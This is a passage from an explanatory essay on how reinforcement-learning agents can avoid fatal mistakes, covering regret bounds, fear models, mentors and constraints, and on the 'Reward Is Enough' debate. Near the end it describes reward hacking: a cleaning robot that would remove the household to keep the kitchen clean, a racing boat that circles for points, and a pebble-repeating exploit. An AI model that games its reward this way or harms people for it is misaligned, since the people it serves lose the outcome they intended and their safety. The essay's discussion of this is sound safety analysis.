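An agent can make the same decision by weighing probabilities. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward over all computable environments, isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified example. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action gives 0 at first, but may switch to 1 at some unknown time and stay there. The agent initially thinks there is an even chance that this will never happen, and it discounts later rewards by 0.9 per step. Trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, on a scale where always choosing the safe action is worth 0.5, so the agent should try it. If the second action still gives 0 at step 100, the probability that it will never switch rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent should give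 up.

This agent explores only while doing so seems worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. But its caution depends entirely on the probabilities it starts with, so in the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent that starts with equal probabilities still has to guess.

### Most mistakes can be undone

Most mistakes aren't fatal. A robot can pick up a dropped pen, and a driver who misses a turning can go back. For tasks like these, the assumption of a finite diameter is reasonable, and so are the guarantees that depend on it.

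Slow recovery can still make learning take much longer. Auer and colleagues guarantee that UCRL2 reaches a given average regret after a number of steps that grows roughly as the square of the diameter. If repairs take ten times as long and the diameter grows tenfold, that number rises about a hundredfold. Their lower bound implies that, in the worst case, any algorithm would need at least ten times as many steps.

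The objection also relies on the kinds of mistakes people make, but people already avoid the worst ones, and an agent that tries everything does not. If each of the agent's mistakes independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being irreversible, the agent has a 63% chance of making at least one irreversible mistake in its first thousand.

It is also not always obvious which mistakes can be undone. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) describes zones that give no immediate sign of trouble but that an agent can't reliably escape. A car that enters an icy bend too fast is in such a zone for a second or two before it leaves the road. The mistake was entering too fast, but every action between then and leaving the road may look harmless. The algorithm Ameloot studies can trace a danger back to the actions that led into it, but only after the agent has experienced the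 harm.

### Dangers resemble one another

An agent that has fallen off a kerb could reasonably be careful near a cliff. The Heaven or Hell problem rules out this kind of inference because its two actions are indistinguishable, but real dangers are rarely indistinguishable from safe choices. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after a serious but not fatal case of food poisoning. Their model doesn't include this kind of learning, which they leave for future work.

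Their model does assume that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If an agent uses the right action for situation s′ in situation s, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most

L × (distance between s and s′)

where L is a fixed number. They compare spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If L were 0.05 per millimetre, treating the larger spot like the smaller one would add at most half a percentage point to the risk.

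This holds only if the agent measures distance in a way that reflects the danger. If the risk jumped for spots above 3 mm, the two spots would look almost the same, but the agent should treat them as very different. A frozen lake with thick ice looks much like one with thin ice, so an agent that has safely crossed the first might walk onto the second.

To judge a new situation by resemblance, the agent also needs known examples to compare it with, and situations can differ in many ways at once. If ten features matter, and the agent needs a known example at every tenth of the range of each, it needs 10¹⁰, or ten billion, examples. Plaut and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that resemblance isn't enough in general, even if the agent can ask a mentor for help. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor could certainly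 have avoided one. They obtain a better result only when the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn.

### A fleet can learn from its losses

People know which mushrooms are poisonous partly because other people ate them. Similarly, a company with many robots can lose one and use what it learns to protect the rest. This is the strongest of the three objections because a group can make repeated attempts even when no single member can.

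A few agents are enough to get one across the cliff corridor if they go one at a time, share their records, and never repeat a step that killed another agent. The first agent to reach each square has an even chance of falling, and after that the others know the right move. The group loses two agents on average and four at most, so a group of five always gets at least one across.

The losses must come early enough for the others to act on them. If all five set off at once and can't share what they learn on the way, the chance that anyone crosses is only 1 − (15/16)⁵, or 28%. Similarly, if a group of cars receives the same software update on the same night and a fault in it takes a month to appear, they will all have been driving with the fault for a month by the time the first one fails.

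Even when the warnings arrive in time, someone has to bear the losses. A company might accept losing four cheap robots, but not four taxis with passengers in them. In Kosoy's example of a spaceship, there may not even be a fleet, because each ship costs too much.

Learning from losses also requires that one agent's failure leave the others unharmed. If a laboratory accidentally releases a pathogen that spreads around the world, other laboratories cannot watch from a safe distance and improve their procedures. A thousand agents who share one Heaven or Hell choice have only one attempt between them, so the regret calculation is the same as for one agent.

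## Ways of avoiding danger without suffering it

Most people who avoid cliffs have never fallen off one. They learned of the danger without suffering it, and an agent with a single attempt at the corridor must do the same. It needs only four bits of information. A yes-or-no answer for each of the four squares would show it which action is forward and raise its chance of crossing from 1/16 to 1. The question is where the agent can get those bits and who bears the burden of obtaining them.

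### Inborn caution

Silver and colleagues, who argue that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence, accept that a newborn gazelle may need to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. It knows to run because earlier gazelles that ran too late left fewer descendants.

Inheritance can't cover everything. Silver and colleagues point out that an agent has limited room for prior knowledge, and that useful prior knowledge is hard to construct. A person might be born in the Arctic and face polar bears and glaciers, or in Africa and face lions and savannah, and can't be born with detailed instructions for every possible place.

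In *The "Visual Cliff"* (1960), Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk tested whether caution about heights is inborn. They placed a board across the middle of a sheet of strong glass. On one side, a checked pattern lay directly under the glass. On the other, the pattern lay on the floor below, so that side looked like a drop. Of 36 infants aged 6 to 14 months, 27 left the board, and only three of those crawled over the apparent drop. Chicks less than a day old always chose the shallow side.

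The chicks had had little chance to learn from falling, so their caution was almost certainly inborn. Mice seem to have a similar caution, which *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights* traces to a particular pathway in the brains of males. The infants are weaker evidence for inborn caution, because a baby has to crawl to take the test and by then has already had some practice. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* disputes Gibson and Walk's conclusion that infants avoid drops at the first opportunity. Mothers notice a period after crawling begins when their babies would fall off a bed or down a staircase if nobody stopped them, so wariness seems to depend on experience of moving about.

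Inborn caution can be part of an agent's policy or part of its reward. A reflex, such as running from a lion, is a fixed piece of the policy. A fear of heights works more like a fixed piece of the reward. Standing near an edge feels bad from the start, so the animal learns by trial and error to stay away from edges. A designer can imitate this by subtracting a point from a robot's reward whenever it comes within a metre of a drop. The robot still learns to avoid drops by reinforcement, but the designer already knew that drops were dangerous.

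A fixed fear also produces false alarms. About 30% of people feel some discomfort at heights even when they are safe, and about 6% have acrophobia, a fear severe enough to need treatment.

### Small falls

Infants learn about slopes and drops largely by falling. Karen Adolph and colleagues recorded infants aged 12 to 19 months at play and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour (*How Do You Learn to Walk?*, 2012). *How do novice and improver walkers move in their home environments?*, a study of videos taken at home, found that more experienced walkers fall less often.

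Toddlers' falls while walking must be very mild. The review *Anthropo-Mechanical Cradles* describes a survey of 11,644 babies up to six months old, whose parents reported 3,357 falls, about half of them from a bed or couch. Only 21 of the falls, about 0.6%, caused a concussion or fracture. If falls while walking were as dangerous, a toddler who fell 17 times an hour would suffer such an injury about every nine hours of play. Toddlers can learn by trial and error because they are short and slow, and because an adult usually keeps them away from staircases.

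Adolph also tested infants on a walkway with an adjustable slope, using a method described in *Decisions at the Brink*. The slope can be set from 0 to 50 degrees in two-degree steps, and the researchers first find the steepest slope each infant can manage. An experimenter walks alongside to catch the infant. Infants become more cautious over repeated sessions, even though they have had the chance to learn that somebody will catch them.

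Babies who have just learned to crawl go headlong down slopes that are far too steep for them. Over weeks of crawling, their judgement improves until they refuse the slopes they can't manage. According to *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, Adolph found that none of this judgement carried over when they started to walk, and they misjudged the same slopes again. They had apparently learned how steep a slope they could crawl down, not that steep slopes are dangerous in general. A robot that gets new legs or new control software might also need to relearn its limits.

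Learning from small falls is reinforcement learning in the narrow sense, with actual trials and failures. It protects an infant from a large drop only if the caution it produces extends to larger drops, and if someone prevents a large fall in the meantime.

### Pain and learned fear

Pain lets people learn about some dangers without being badly hurt. Skin starts to hurt at about 45 °C, a temperature at which it takes hours to burn, so a person who touches a hot pan usually pulls back with little or no damage. The pain acts as an innate penalty for getting close to an injury. But it doesn't warn of every danger. For example, people can't feel a lethal dose of gamma rays as they receive it, presumably because our ancestors hardly ever encountered one.

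Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, built a learned version of this penalty for artificial agents to address a problem in deep Q-networks, which train on a store of recent experiences. Once such an agent avoids a disaster, its new experiences no longer include any. As the old ones drop out of the store, the network forgets them, and the policy can drift back towards the disaster. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that must occasionally hit pedestrians to remember that it shouldn't. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the agent forgets that too.

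Their agent has a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F that a disaster will follow within a set number of steps. Whenever a disaster happens, the agent permanently stores the states that led up to it. The fear model trains on equal numbers of these dangerous states and of safe ones. The agent then lowers its learning target for each move. Leaving out the discount, the target is

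R + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where Q(s′, a′) is the learned value of taking action a′ in the next state s′, and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty.

In one test, a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. An ordinary deep Q-network learned to stay near the top, but then began always moving uphill, and kept dying periodically. Every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 attempts. In another test, the agent balanced a pole on a moving cart. A warning five steps before the pole fell came too late to help, so the researchers trained the fear model to look 20 steps ahead. On the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent with a fear model scored more points than the ordinary one but died about as often.

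Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty does little harm if the best policy rarely enters dangerous states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in those states, the agent loses at most λε in average reward, where λ is the fear factor. With ε at 1% and the fear factor of 0.5 used for Atari, the loss is at most 0.005. With the factor of 40 used on the hill, the limit is 0.4, which is a weak guarantee.

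The assumption fails in the cliff corridor, because every square is one step from the edge. Suppose the fear model gives each square a danger of 1. An agent that walks to the end enters three more squares and receives 1 − 3λ, while one that jumps off immediately receives −λ. If λ is above 1/2, the agent does better by jumping. Fear of being near the cliff is useful when there is a way around it, but here the agent needs to fear jumping off.

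The method also requires the agent to have experienced disasters and to recognise them afterwards. It can stop an agent from repeating a fatal mistake only if the agent, or a copy of it, survives the first one.

### Imagined failures

In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes creatures by how they find out what to do. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries actions and repeats those that bring rewards, which works unless an early mistake kills it. A Popperian creature first tries actions in its head and discards the bad ones. Dennett took the idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that this lets our hypotheses die in our place.

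Engineers can let an agent make its dangerous mistakes in a simulator. For *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple built Gigaflow, a fast traffic simulator in which copies of one driving policy share the road. The policy learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, without any recordings of human driving, and its crashes used up only computing time. It covered 1.6 billion kilometres, which would take a person driving 20,000 kilometres a year 80,000 years. In simulated tests, the finished policy drove for an average of 17.5 years between incidents, but these tests don't show how often it would crash on a real road.

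An agent can also learn the simulator. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to predict the game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. It first learned to copy the players, then improved by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions, without playing the real game. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings. Obtaining them takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred, but an agent that acted at random would almost never succeed. The human players had already gathered the information it learned from, and had suffered any deaths in the game that this involved.

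In both cases, the danger must already be in the model. A car trained in a traffic simulator without ice can't learn there to slow down for it. If a danger turns up on average once in 10,000 hours of play, 2,500 hours of recordings have only a 22% chance of containing it, and the chance is lower still if the players are careful. A model trained only on successful crossings of the corridor has no examples of stepping off, so its prediction for that action has no data behind it. If that prediction happens to be favourable, an agent that searches the model for high reward will step off in the real corridor and fall.

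However, the model doesn't need an example of the exact danger if it represents the causes. Someone who has dropped cups and tripped on stairs can work out what would happen if they stepped off a cliff. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, makes this argument in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He writes that a reinforcement learner might need thousands of trials to find out that a car skids if it enters a bend too fast, while people can predict this from their general understanding of physics. He estimates that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. At 50 kilometres an hour, that is 1,000 kilometres, less than a millionth of the distance the Gigaflow policy drove.

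The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the teenager has already spent many years learning how objects move, while the Gigaflow policy started with nothing. But the value of that earlier learning is also LeCun's point. In his proposed design, a machine would learn a world model mostly by watching, then choose actions by predicting their results. A fixed part of the machine would rate predicted outcomes as painful or pleasant, much as inborn fear does. LeCun would use trial and error sparingly, for example to correct the model when a plan's result differs from the prediction.

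Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, has pointed out that people sometimes succeed at elaborate, unfamiliar plans on the first try, as in moon landings and prison escapes. He wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet invented a reinforcement-learning algorithm that could do such things in open-ended surroundings with rare rewards and little data. He meant systems that get nearly all of their behaviour from reinforcement learning, not language models, which start with a great deal of human knowledge.

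The moon landing was partly rehearsed. The astronauts had practised in simulators, and two months earlier the crew of Apollo 10 had flown the same type of lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. NASA had also redesigned the spacecraft after a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967. Nobody could rehearse the last 15 kilometres with the real lander on the real moon, but the crew of Apollo 11 still landed it. They and the engineers had broken the flight into parts that they could test separately, and relied on physics to predict how the parts would work together. Prison escapes are another of Byrnes's examples, though we hear more about those that succeed than about those that fail. Existing algorithms can plan with a model that somebody supplies or that they learn from recordings. Byrnes's examples also require people to notice what their model leaves out and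 devise a harmless test for it, and the methods described so far don't explain how people do that.

### Other people's experience

Susan Mineka and colleagues showed in *Observational Conditioning of Snake Fear in Rhesus Monkeys* (1984) that monkeys can learn a fear by watching others. Six monkeys that had grown up in a laboratory and did not fear snakes watched monkeys from the wild react with terror to a snake. Five of the six became intensely afraid of snakes themselves. They were still afraid three months later, although no snake had ever harmed them.

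Michael Cook and Mineka later edited videotapes so that the frightened monkey seemed to be reacting to various objects. Monkeys that watched the tapes learned to fear a toy snake or a toy crocodile, but not flowers or a toy rabbit. They seem to have had an inborn readiness to fear some things more readily than others, which became actual fear only after they saw another monkey's reaction.

Human infants also use other people's reactions. *Decisions at the Brink* discusses an experiment in which mothers stood on the far side of a visual cliff and posed a facial expression. When the mothers looked happy, 74% of the infants crossed, and when they looked fearful, none did. The experiment may exaggerate how much infants rely on their mothers, since each baby had only one trial and the drop was the same whatever the baby's ability. With the adjustable slope, Catherine Tamis-LeMonda, Adolph and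 colleagues found in *When Infants Take Mothers' Advice* (2008) that 18-month-olds mostly ignored encouragement on slopes that were clearly too steep and warnings on slopes that were clearly safe. The infants followed the advice on slopes near the limit of their ability, where they could not tell for themselves whether the slope was safe.

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, gave an artificial agent warnings about fatal states, much as a frightened parent might warn a child. The warnings are a few short sequences of images that lead up to a fatal state, each with a value for how bad it is. The agent stores them in a memory and compares them with what it sees as it moves. The closer the match, the larger the penalty it gives itself. The researchers use sequences because the agent can learn the wrong lesson from a single image. For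 example, a driver who fears any view of another car can't drive in traffic, but a series of views can show that the other car is getting closer.

The researchers tested the agent in a simulated street where walking into the road ends the attempt without a penalty. It learned to avoid the road and complete the task. When they changed the threshold for activating its fear, it showed a range of behaviour that they compare to anxiety disorders. The agent still learns by reinforcement, but its designers chose the examples, so they had to know what was fatal. One simulated street is also limited evidence that the method would work elsewhere.

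Speech and writing can warn people who are too far away to see a frightened face. A person can read about an avalanche that happened a century ago on another continent. Dennett uses the term "Gregorian creatures", after the psychologist Richard Gregory, for creatures that borrow tools for thinking from their culture. Language models rely heavily on this kind of learning, since they are trained on many descriptions of accidents before they take any action. But a robot can use a warning about thin ice only if it can recognize thin ice through its camera.

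Warnings can also be wrong. In the Heaven or Hell problem, choosing by coin toss loses half of the possible reward on average, and a warning that is right 90% of the time reduces the loss to a tenth of the possible reward. The chance of an error grows with the number of choices. An agent that gets a separate warning on each square of the corridor has a 66% chance of crossing if each warning is 90% reliable, and a 96% chance if each is 99% reliable.

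Sanchez and colleagues include a factor for how reliable an adviser is, but set it to 1, which treats the adviser as fully reliable, as a young child might treat a parent. An agent that trusts every warning cannot discover which ones are false. For example, parents have long told children to wait after a meal before they swim, with little evidence that it prevents drowning, and a child who always waits never finds out whether waiting was necessary.

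### Asking for help

A warning has to be ready in advance, while a mentor can answer a question about the situation at hand. But an agent that asks about everything is no use on its own, and one that asks too little may fail to ask before the fatal step. Plaut and colleagues give a rule for deciding. Their agent keeps a running prediction of what the mentor would do, along with a list of unfamiliar situations in which it asked and what the mentor did. At each step, it does the following:

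1. It predicts the mentor's action in the present situation.
2. It finds the most similar situation on its list in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If the distance between the two situations is at most a threshold ε, it takes the predicted action itself.
4. If not, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor shows it, and adds the situation to the list.

In familiar situations it also asks occasionally at random, to improve its predictions.

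The list limits the damage from a wrong prediction. The agent acts alone only when the mentor has taken the same action in a situation at most ε away. Under the paper's assumption about similar situations, a mistake then adds at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe, where L is the same constant as before. So the total added risk is at most Lε times the number of wrong predictions.

Suppose that only one feature of a situation matters, such as the size of a spot on an X-ray, and the agent runs for T steps. In the proof, leaving out constants and logarithms, ε is 1/√T and the agent asks T^(3/4) questions, which limits it to about T^(1/4) wrong predictions. Over a million steps, that means about 32,000 questions and 32 wrong predictions. Each wrong prediction adds at most L/1,000 to the risk, so together they add at most 0.032L. Over a hundred million steps, the agent makes about 100 wrong predictions,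 but each adds at most L/10,000, so the total falls to at most 0.01L.

Both the total risk and the risk per step shrink as the planned run gets longer. Plaut and colleagues also prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and that the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. They believe this is the first such guarantee for an agent that faces irreversible mistakes and endlessly varied situations without resets.

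The price rises steeply with the number of features. With n features, the share of steps spent asking shrinks only as 1/T^(1/(2n+2)):

| Features that matter | Share of steps spent asking in a run of a million | Length of run needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million steps |
| 2 | 10% | 1 trillion steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |

Including constants and logarithms would change these figures but not the pattern. A camera image has far more than ten features, so in practice this agent would ask almost all the time. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

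The guarantee also requires the agent to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which amounts to always recognising an unfamiliar one. No existing system can do this reliably. The agent must observe everything relevant, and the mentor's policy must come from a known family that is simple enough to learn. The mentor must always be available before the agent acts. A car at 30 metres a second covers 45 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver might need to take over, so it must alert the driver well before it reaches the danger. Finally, the agent is only about as safe as its mentor.

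Kosoy had earlier proved a result for an agent that can hand over single actions to an adviser. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the adviser behaves. It periodically picks one according to its current probability and follows the best policy for that hypothesis until the next pick. The agent takes an action itself only if the adviser might take it under every hypothesis not yet ruled out, because it assumes that the adviser never enters a trap. Otherwise, it lets the adviser act and learns from what happens.

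In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent begins with two hypotheses, and neither action is safe under both. Instead of guessing, the agent lets the adviser make the first move, and that move shows it which action leads to Heaven.

Kosoy's adviser only has to avoid traps and take the best action with at least some small probability. The agent can then become nearly optimal and outperform the adviser. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent approaches the mentor's performance, but their result allows for situations that never repeat exactly, while Kosoy assumes a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses. With N hypotheses, Kosoy's upper bound on the average loss is roughly N^(3/2) divided by the fourth root of the number of steps the agent plans for, ignoring other factors. This is about 9% for two hypotheses and a million steps, but with a thousand hypotheses the bound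 guarantees nothing unless the agent plans for more than 10¹⁸ steps.

Kosoy's agent plans to maximise reward, whereas the agent of Plaut and colleagues never observes reward and learns only from the mentor's actions. It ends up with a high reward if the mentor does, but the method is much closer to imitation than to learning from a score.

### Constraints

A designer who knows about a danger can also forbid it, or limit how often it may happen. Researchers describe this as a constrained Markov decision process, in which each step has a cost C as well as a reward R. The agent has to

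maximise E[R₁ + R₂ + …] while keeping E[C₁ + C₂ + …] ≤ d

where E again stands for the average and d is a limit that the designer chooses. For the taxi company that wanted the fastest trips with at most a 1% chance of a crash each day, C is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and d is 0.01. The company doesn't have to decide how many minutes a crash is worth.

An agent given a limit on danger still needs to know which actions stay within it. Some researchers assume that the agent knows from the start exactly which actions are unsafe. Others let the agent learn this, but Plaut and colleagues list what two such methods need: a policy already known to be safer than the limit requires, a periodic reset, and costs the agent can observe.

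The safe policy has to be safer than the limit because the difference pays for exploration. Suppose the taxi knows a slow road with a 0.2% chance of a crash. It also has an unknown road, which in the worst case is certain to cause one. If the taxi takes the unknown road on a fraction x of days, its average risk could be as high as

x × 1 + (1 − x) × 0.002

This stays below 0.01 if x is at most about 0.008, so the taxi can try the unknown road about once every 125 days. If the slow road had a risk of exactly 1%, the taxi could never try anything else.

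The reset matters just as much, because the limit applies to an average. A company with many taxis can replace one that crashes and continue the next day, but an irreplaceable taxi with a 1% chance of crashing each day would probably not last 100 days. The designer could set d to zero, but then the agent in the cliff corridor could not choose between its two actions on the first square unless somebody had told it which one was safe.

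A railing beside the corridor would solve the problem without any learning, because whoever built it knew where the cliff was. Engineers often do the same with software that overrides an agent's unsafe commands. The agent can then use reinforcement learning as usual to choose among the remaining actions. This approach is sensible when the engineers know the dangers well enough to block them.

### The problem and the method

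Whether these remedies count as reinforcement learning depends on whether the term means a problem or a way of solving it. Silver and colleagues treat maximising reward as the problem and learning by trial and error as one method for solving it, which they consider the most general and the easiest to scale up. Their definition of an agent includes any system that chooses actions based on what it has observed and done, whatever knowledge it started with.

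On that definition, all of these remedies fit within reinforcement learning. The gazelle's inborn fear is part of the agent, and so is a model that the agent consults before it acts. A mentor is part of the environment, and Kosoy treats the adviser this way in his proof by adding "delegate" to the list of actions. Plaut and colleagues' agent never sees a reward, but it is still solving a reinforcement-learning problem. Reinforcement learning in this sense can deal with fatal dangers, but we can't tell how from the definition.

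Much of the learning in several of these cases still happens by trial and error. That is how the infants learned how steep a slope they could manage and how the Gigaflow policy learned to drive. But failure did little harm in these cases, because people walked beside the infants and built a simulator for the policy. An agent on its own at the start of the real corridor has no such protection. If it already has the four bits, it can cross and collect its reward of 1. Otherwise, the first trial that could supply one of them may kill it.

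## Whether reward is enough for general intelligence

The broadest claim made for reward is that maximising it is enough to account for general intelligence. Silver and colleagues, all then at DeepMind, published this claim in 2021. It covers both what intelligence is for and how to build it, so the distinction between a problem and a method for solving it matters here too.

### The argument

The argument has four premises:

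1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
2. A goal can take the form of a reward to maximise.
3. In a rich enough world, maximising almost any reward takes all the abilities that we associate with intelligence.
4. An agent that learns by trial and error can, in practice, find behaviour that does this.

The definition of intelligence comes from John McCarthy. The premise about goals is close to Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds only for preferences that meet certain conditions.

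To illustrate what a rich world demands of an agent, Silver and colleagues imagine one that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. It may need to recognise pebbles, find its way to beaches and understand how tides move stones. It could collect more by persuading people to help, and more still by quarrying and shaping new pebbles or setting up a company. These strategies require abilities such as language and engineering, which the agent is not directly rewarded for. They expect many other rewards to lead to similar abilities, because the difficulty comes from the world rather than the reward.

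The claim is that language would appear even in an agent whose reward has nothing to do with language. This is stronger than saying that some reward exists for any behaviour, since a designer who wants grammatical sentences can reward them directly. If the claim is true, reward would explain why abilities exist as well as what they do. For example, an animal tells crocodiles from logs because crocodiles might eat it, whereas a program trained on labelled photographs can make the same distinction without having any use for it.

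The first three premises make up what Silver and colleagues call their hypothesis, which applies to any agent, however it came to behave as it does. The premise about trial and error is a separate conjecture. Maximising reward can require knowledge that an agent has no practical way to learn. Suppose, for example, that a safe gives a reward of 1 to whoever enters its twelve-digit code. An agent that maximises reward in this world must know the code, but one that tries a new code every second would take about 16,000 years on average to find it.

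Silver and colleagues accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments, and they give no guarantee about how much experience an agent needs. They conjecture only that powerful learners in complex environments will become intelligent in practice. Sutton summarized this view in an AIhub interview, *What is AI?* (2021), saying that reward is enough for the problem but not for the solution. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if nobody builds an intelligent machine by reinforcement learning.

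"Reward Is Enough" uses AlphaZero as its main evidence. Researchers had long treated the openings, shapes, tactics and endgames of Go as separate problems, and they had trouble combining the solutions. AlphaZero, rewarded only for winning, learned them all together. This is good evidence that one reward can produce several abilities that fit together. But Go has fixed rules and a small board, so this result gives little evidence about whether an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would learn to talk.

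### Is it true by definition?

Herbert Roitblat, a psychologist who works on machine learning, objects in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* that the argument is circular and almost too vague to mean anything. It defines intelligence as achieving goals, measures success at goals by reward, and then explains intelligence by reward maximisation. He compares this to the student in a Molière play who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Sutton gave this objection some support when he told AIhub that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

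There is a formal definition of intelligence that works this way. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by the reward it would earn across all environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, and the sum runs over the environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, scaled so that no environment gives a total above 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, so simpler environments get more weight.

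Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits and weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that earns full reward in the simplest environment and nothing elsewhere scores 0.25, while a specialist in the most complex environment scores about 0.03. An agent that earns 0.8 in all three scores 0.325, so the generalist ranks above both specialists.

No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can compute the exact measure. In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander mentions a later, computable approximation. He is disappointed that Silver's paper doesn't offer its own measure, because without one it is unclear when a learner counts as "sufficiently powerful".

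Legg and Hutter define intelligence as a sum of the rewards an agent earns across all environments, so the agent that earns the most is the most intelligent by definition. Silver and colleagues instead propose that general intelligence comes from maximising one reward in one complex world, which corresponds to a single term of that sum. An agent could do perfectly on one term and badly on the rest, as a chess program does. The definition therefore settles the premises about goals and reward, but the premise about rich worlds could still be false.

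Roitblat's complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. If a "rich" world is just one that requires every ability, the premise is empty. We could instead borrow from Legg and Hutter's sum and call a world rich if it puts the agent in many different environments in succession and uses the same reward for success in all of them. A pebble collector that meets a storm, a locked gate and a reluctant landowner has to cope with three environments to keep getting reward. An experimenter could add or remove such obstacles and see which abilities the agent develops.

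### Shortcuts

Silver and colleagues also describe a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness. They write that to maximise it, the robot must recognise utensils, predict mess from conversation, and encourage children to be tidier. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) replies that the robot doesn't need to do any of this. It could destroy the utensils and get rid of the pets, the children and their parents, and the kitchen would then stay clean forever. He concludes that people must tell such a robot beforehand what it must not do.

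The example is convincing as an argument about safety, but the hypothesis is about intelligence, and a robot that could overpower a household would be very capable. The example is a stronger objection to the premise about rich worlds. Once the children are gone, the robot has no reason to learn how to persuade them of anything. An agent has to learn an ability only if no easier method yields as much reward. The boat that circled in a lagoon to collect points, for example, never learned to finish the race.

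The pebble collector might also have a shortcut. If a pebble counts again each time the agent drops it and picks it up, the agent can earn 86,400 points a day by doing this once a second, without leaving the beach. A machine could do it a thousand times faster, so an agent that maximises its reward still has a reason to learn engineering, as long as extra ability brings extra reward. If the designer limited the reward to 86,400 points a day, the agent could earn the maximum with one pebble and would need other abilities only to make sure that nothing interrupted it.

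"Almost any reward" is therefore too broad. The premise is more plausible for rewards that are hard to maximize and that an agent can't earn more easily without the skills in question. Satisfying hunger may be such a reward for a wild squirrel, because food runs out, other animals steal it, and winter comes every year.

### Behaviourism

Glukhov also sees the hypothesis as a new version of radical behaviourism, the school of psychology led by B. F. Skinner, which explained behaviour by an animal's history of rewards and punishments. States and actions in reinforcement learning correspond to Skinner's stimuli and responses. Silver and colleagues had tried to prevent this comparison by pointing out that their agents can build and use an internal state. Glukhov answers that Skinner didn't deny internal states either, but gave them only a minor part in his explanations.

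The comparison with behaviourism is unfair to reinforcement-learning methods. Any explanation of how MuZero plays has to mention its learned model and predictions. Sutton told AIhub that researchers in his field spend their time on what happens inside the mind, a subject behaviourists avoided. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is closer to Skinner's view, since it explains abilities by the rewards they bring and does not specify how the agent works internally.

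The claim that reward is enough may share the fault Noam Chomsky found in Skinner's account of language, though resembling behaviourism doesn't make the claim false. Roitblat recalls Chomsky's example of somebody who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner had to assume that the person had been rewarded in the past for saying that word in response to some feature of the painting. The person could as easily have said "crooked" or suggested lunch, and Skinner could have assumed a past reward for those remarks too.

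The theory that reward explains behaviour is easier to test in machines than in people. AlphaZero's designers wrote its reward, so they can check whether its behaviour serves that reward. We have to guess a person's reward from what the person does. Glukhov points out that the typical innovator can expect little or no financial gain, and that many criminals could earn more from honest work. A defender of the theory can reply that people also want recognition, fulfilment or excitement. But if we add another reward whenever somebody's choices don't fit, no behaviour could count against the theory.

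Some abilities may also have no reward of their own. Roitblat borrows an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who described the decorated triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice. The spaces were a by-product of the arches, not the reason for building them. Likewise, the ability to prove theorems is probably a by-product of other abilities, since few of our ancestors can have had more children because of it. This weakens reward as an explanation of each separate ability. It is less of a problem for someone trying to build an intelligent machine, who would welcome useful abilities that didn't need their own reward.

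### One brain, several signals

Steven Byrnes doubts that one reward signal could train a whole brain. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), he imagines designing a bird that learns to sing. If a better song brings a higher reward, the bird learns to sing well, but a poor singer, which needs practice most, gets little reward from it and leaves to look for food. If a worse song brings a higher reward, the bird practises but has a reason to sing badly. Rewarding improvement also fails, because a bird that improves slowly would give up.

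The solution is to send different signals to different parts of the brain. The part that controls the song gets more reward when the song is better, and the part that decides how to spend time gets more reward for practising when the song is worse. Byrnes cites research on songbirds by Fee and Goldberg and says that this solution evolved.

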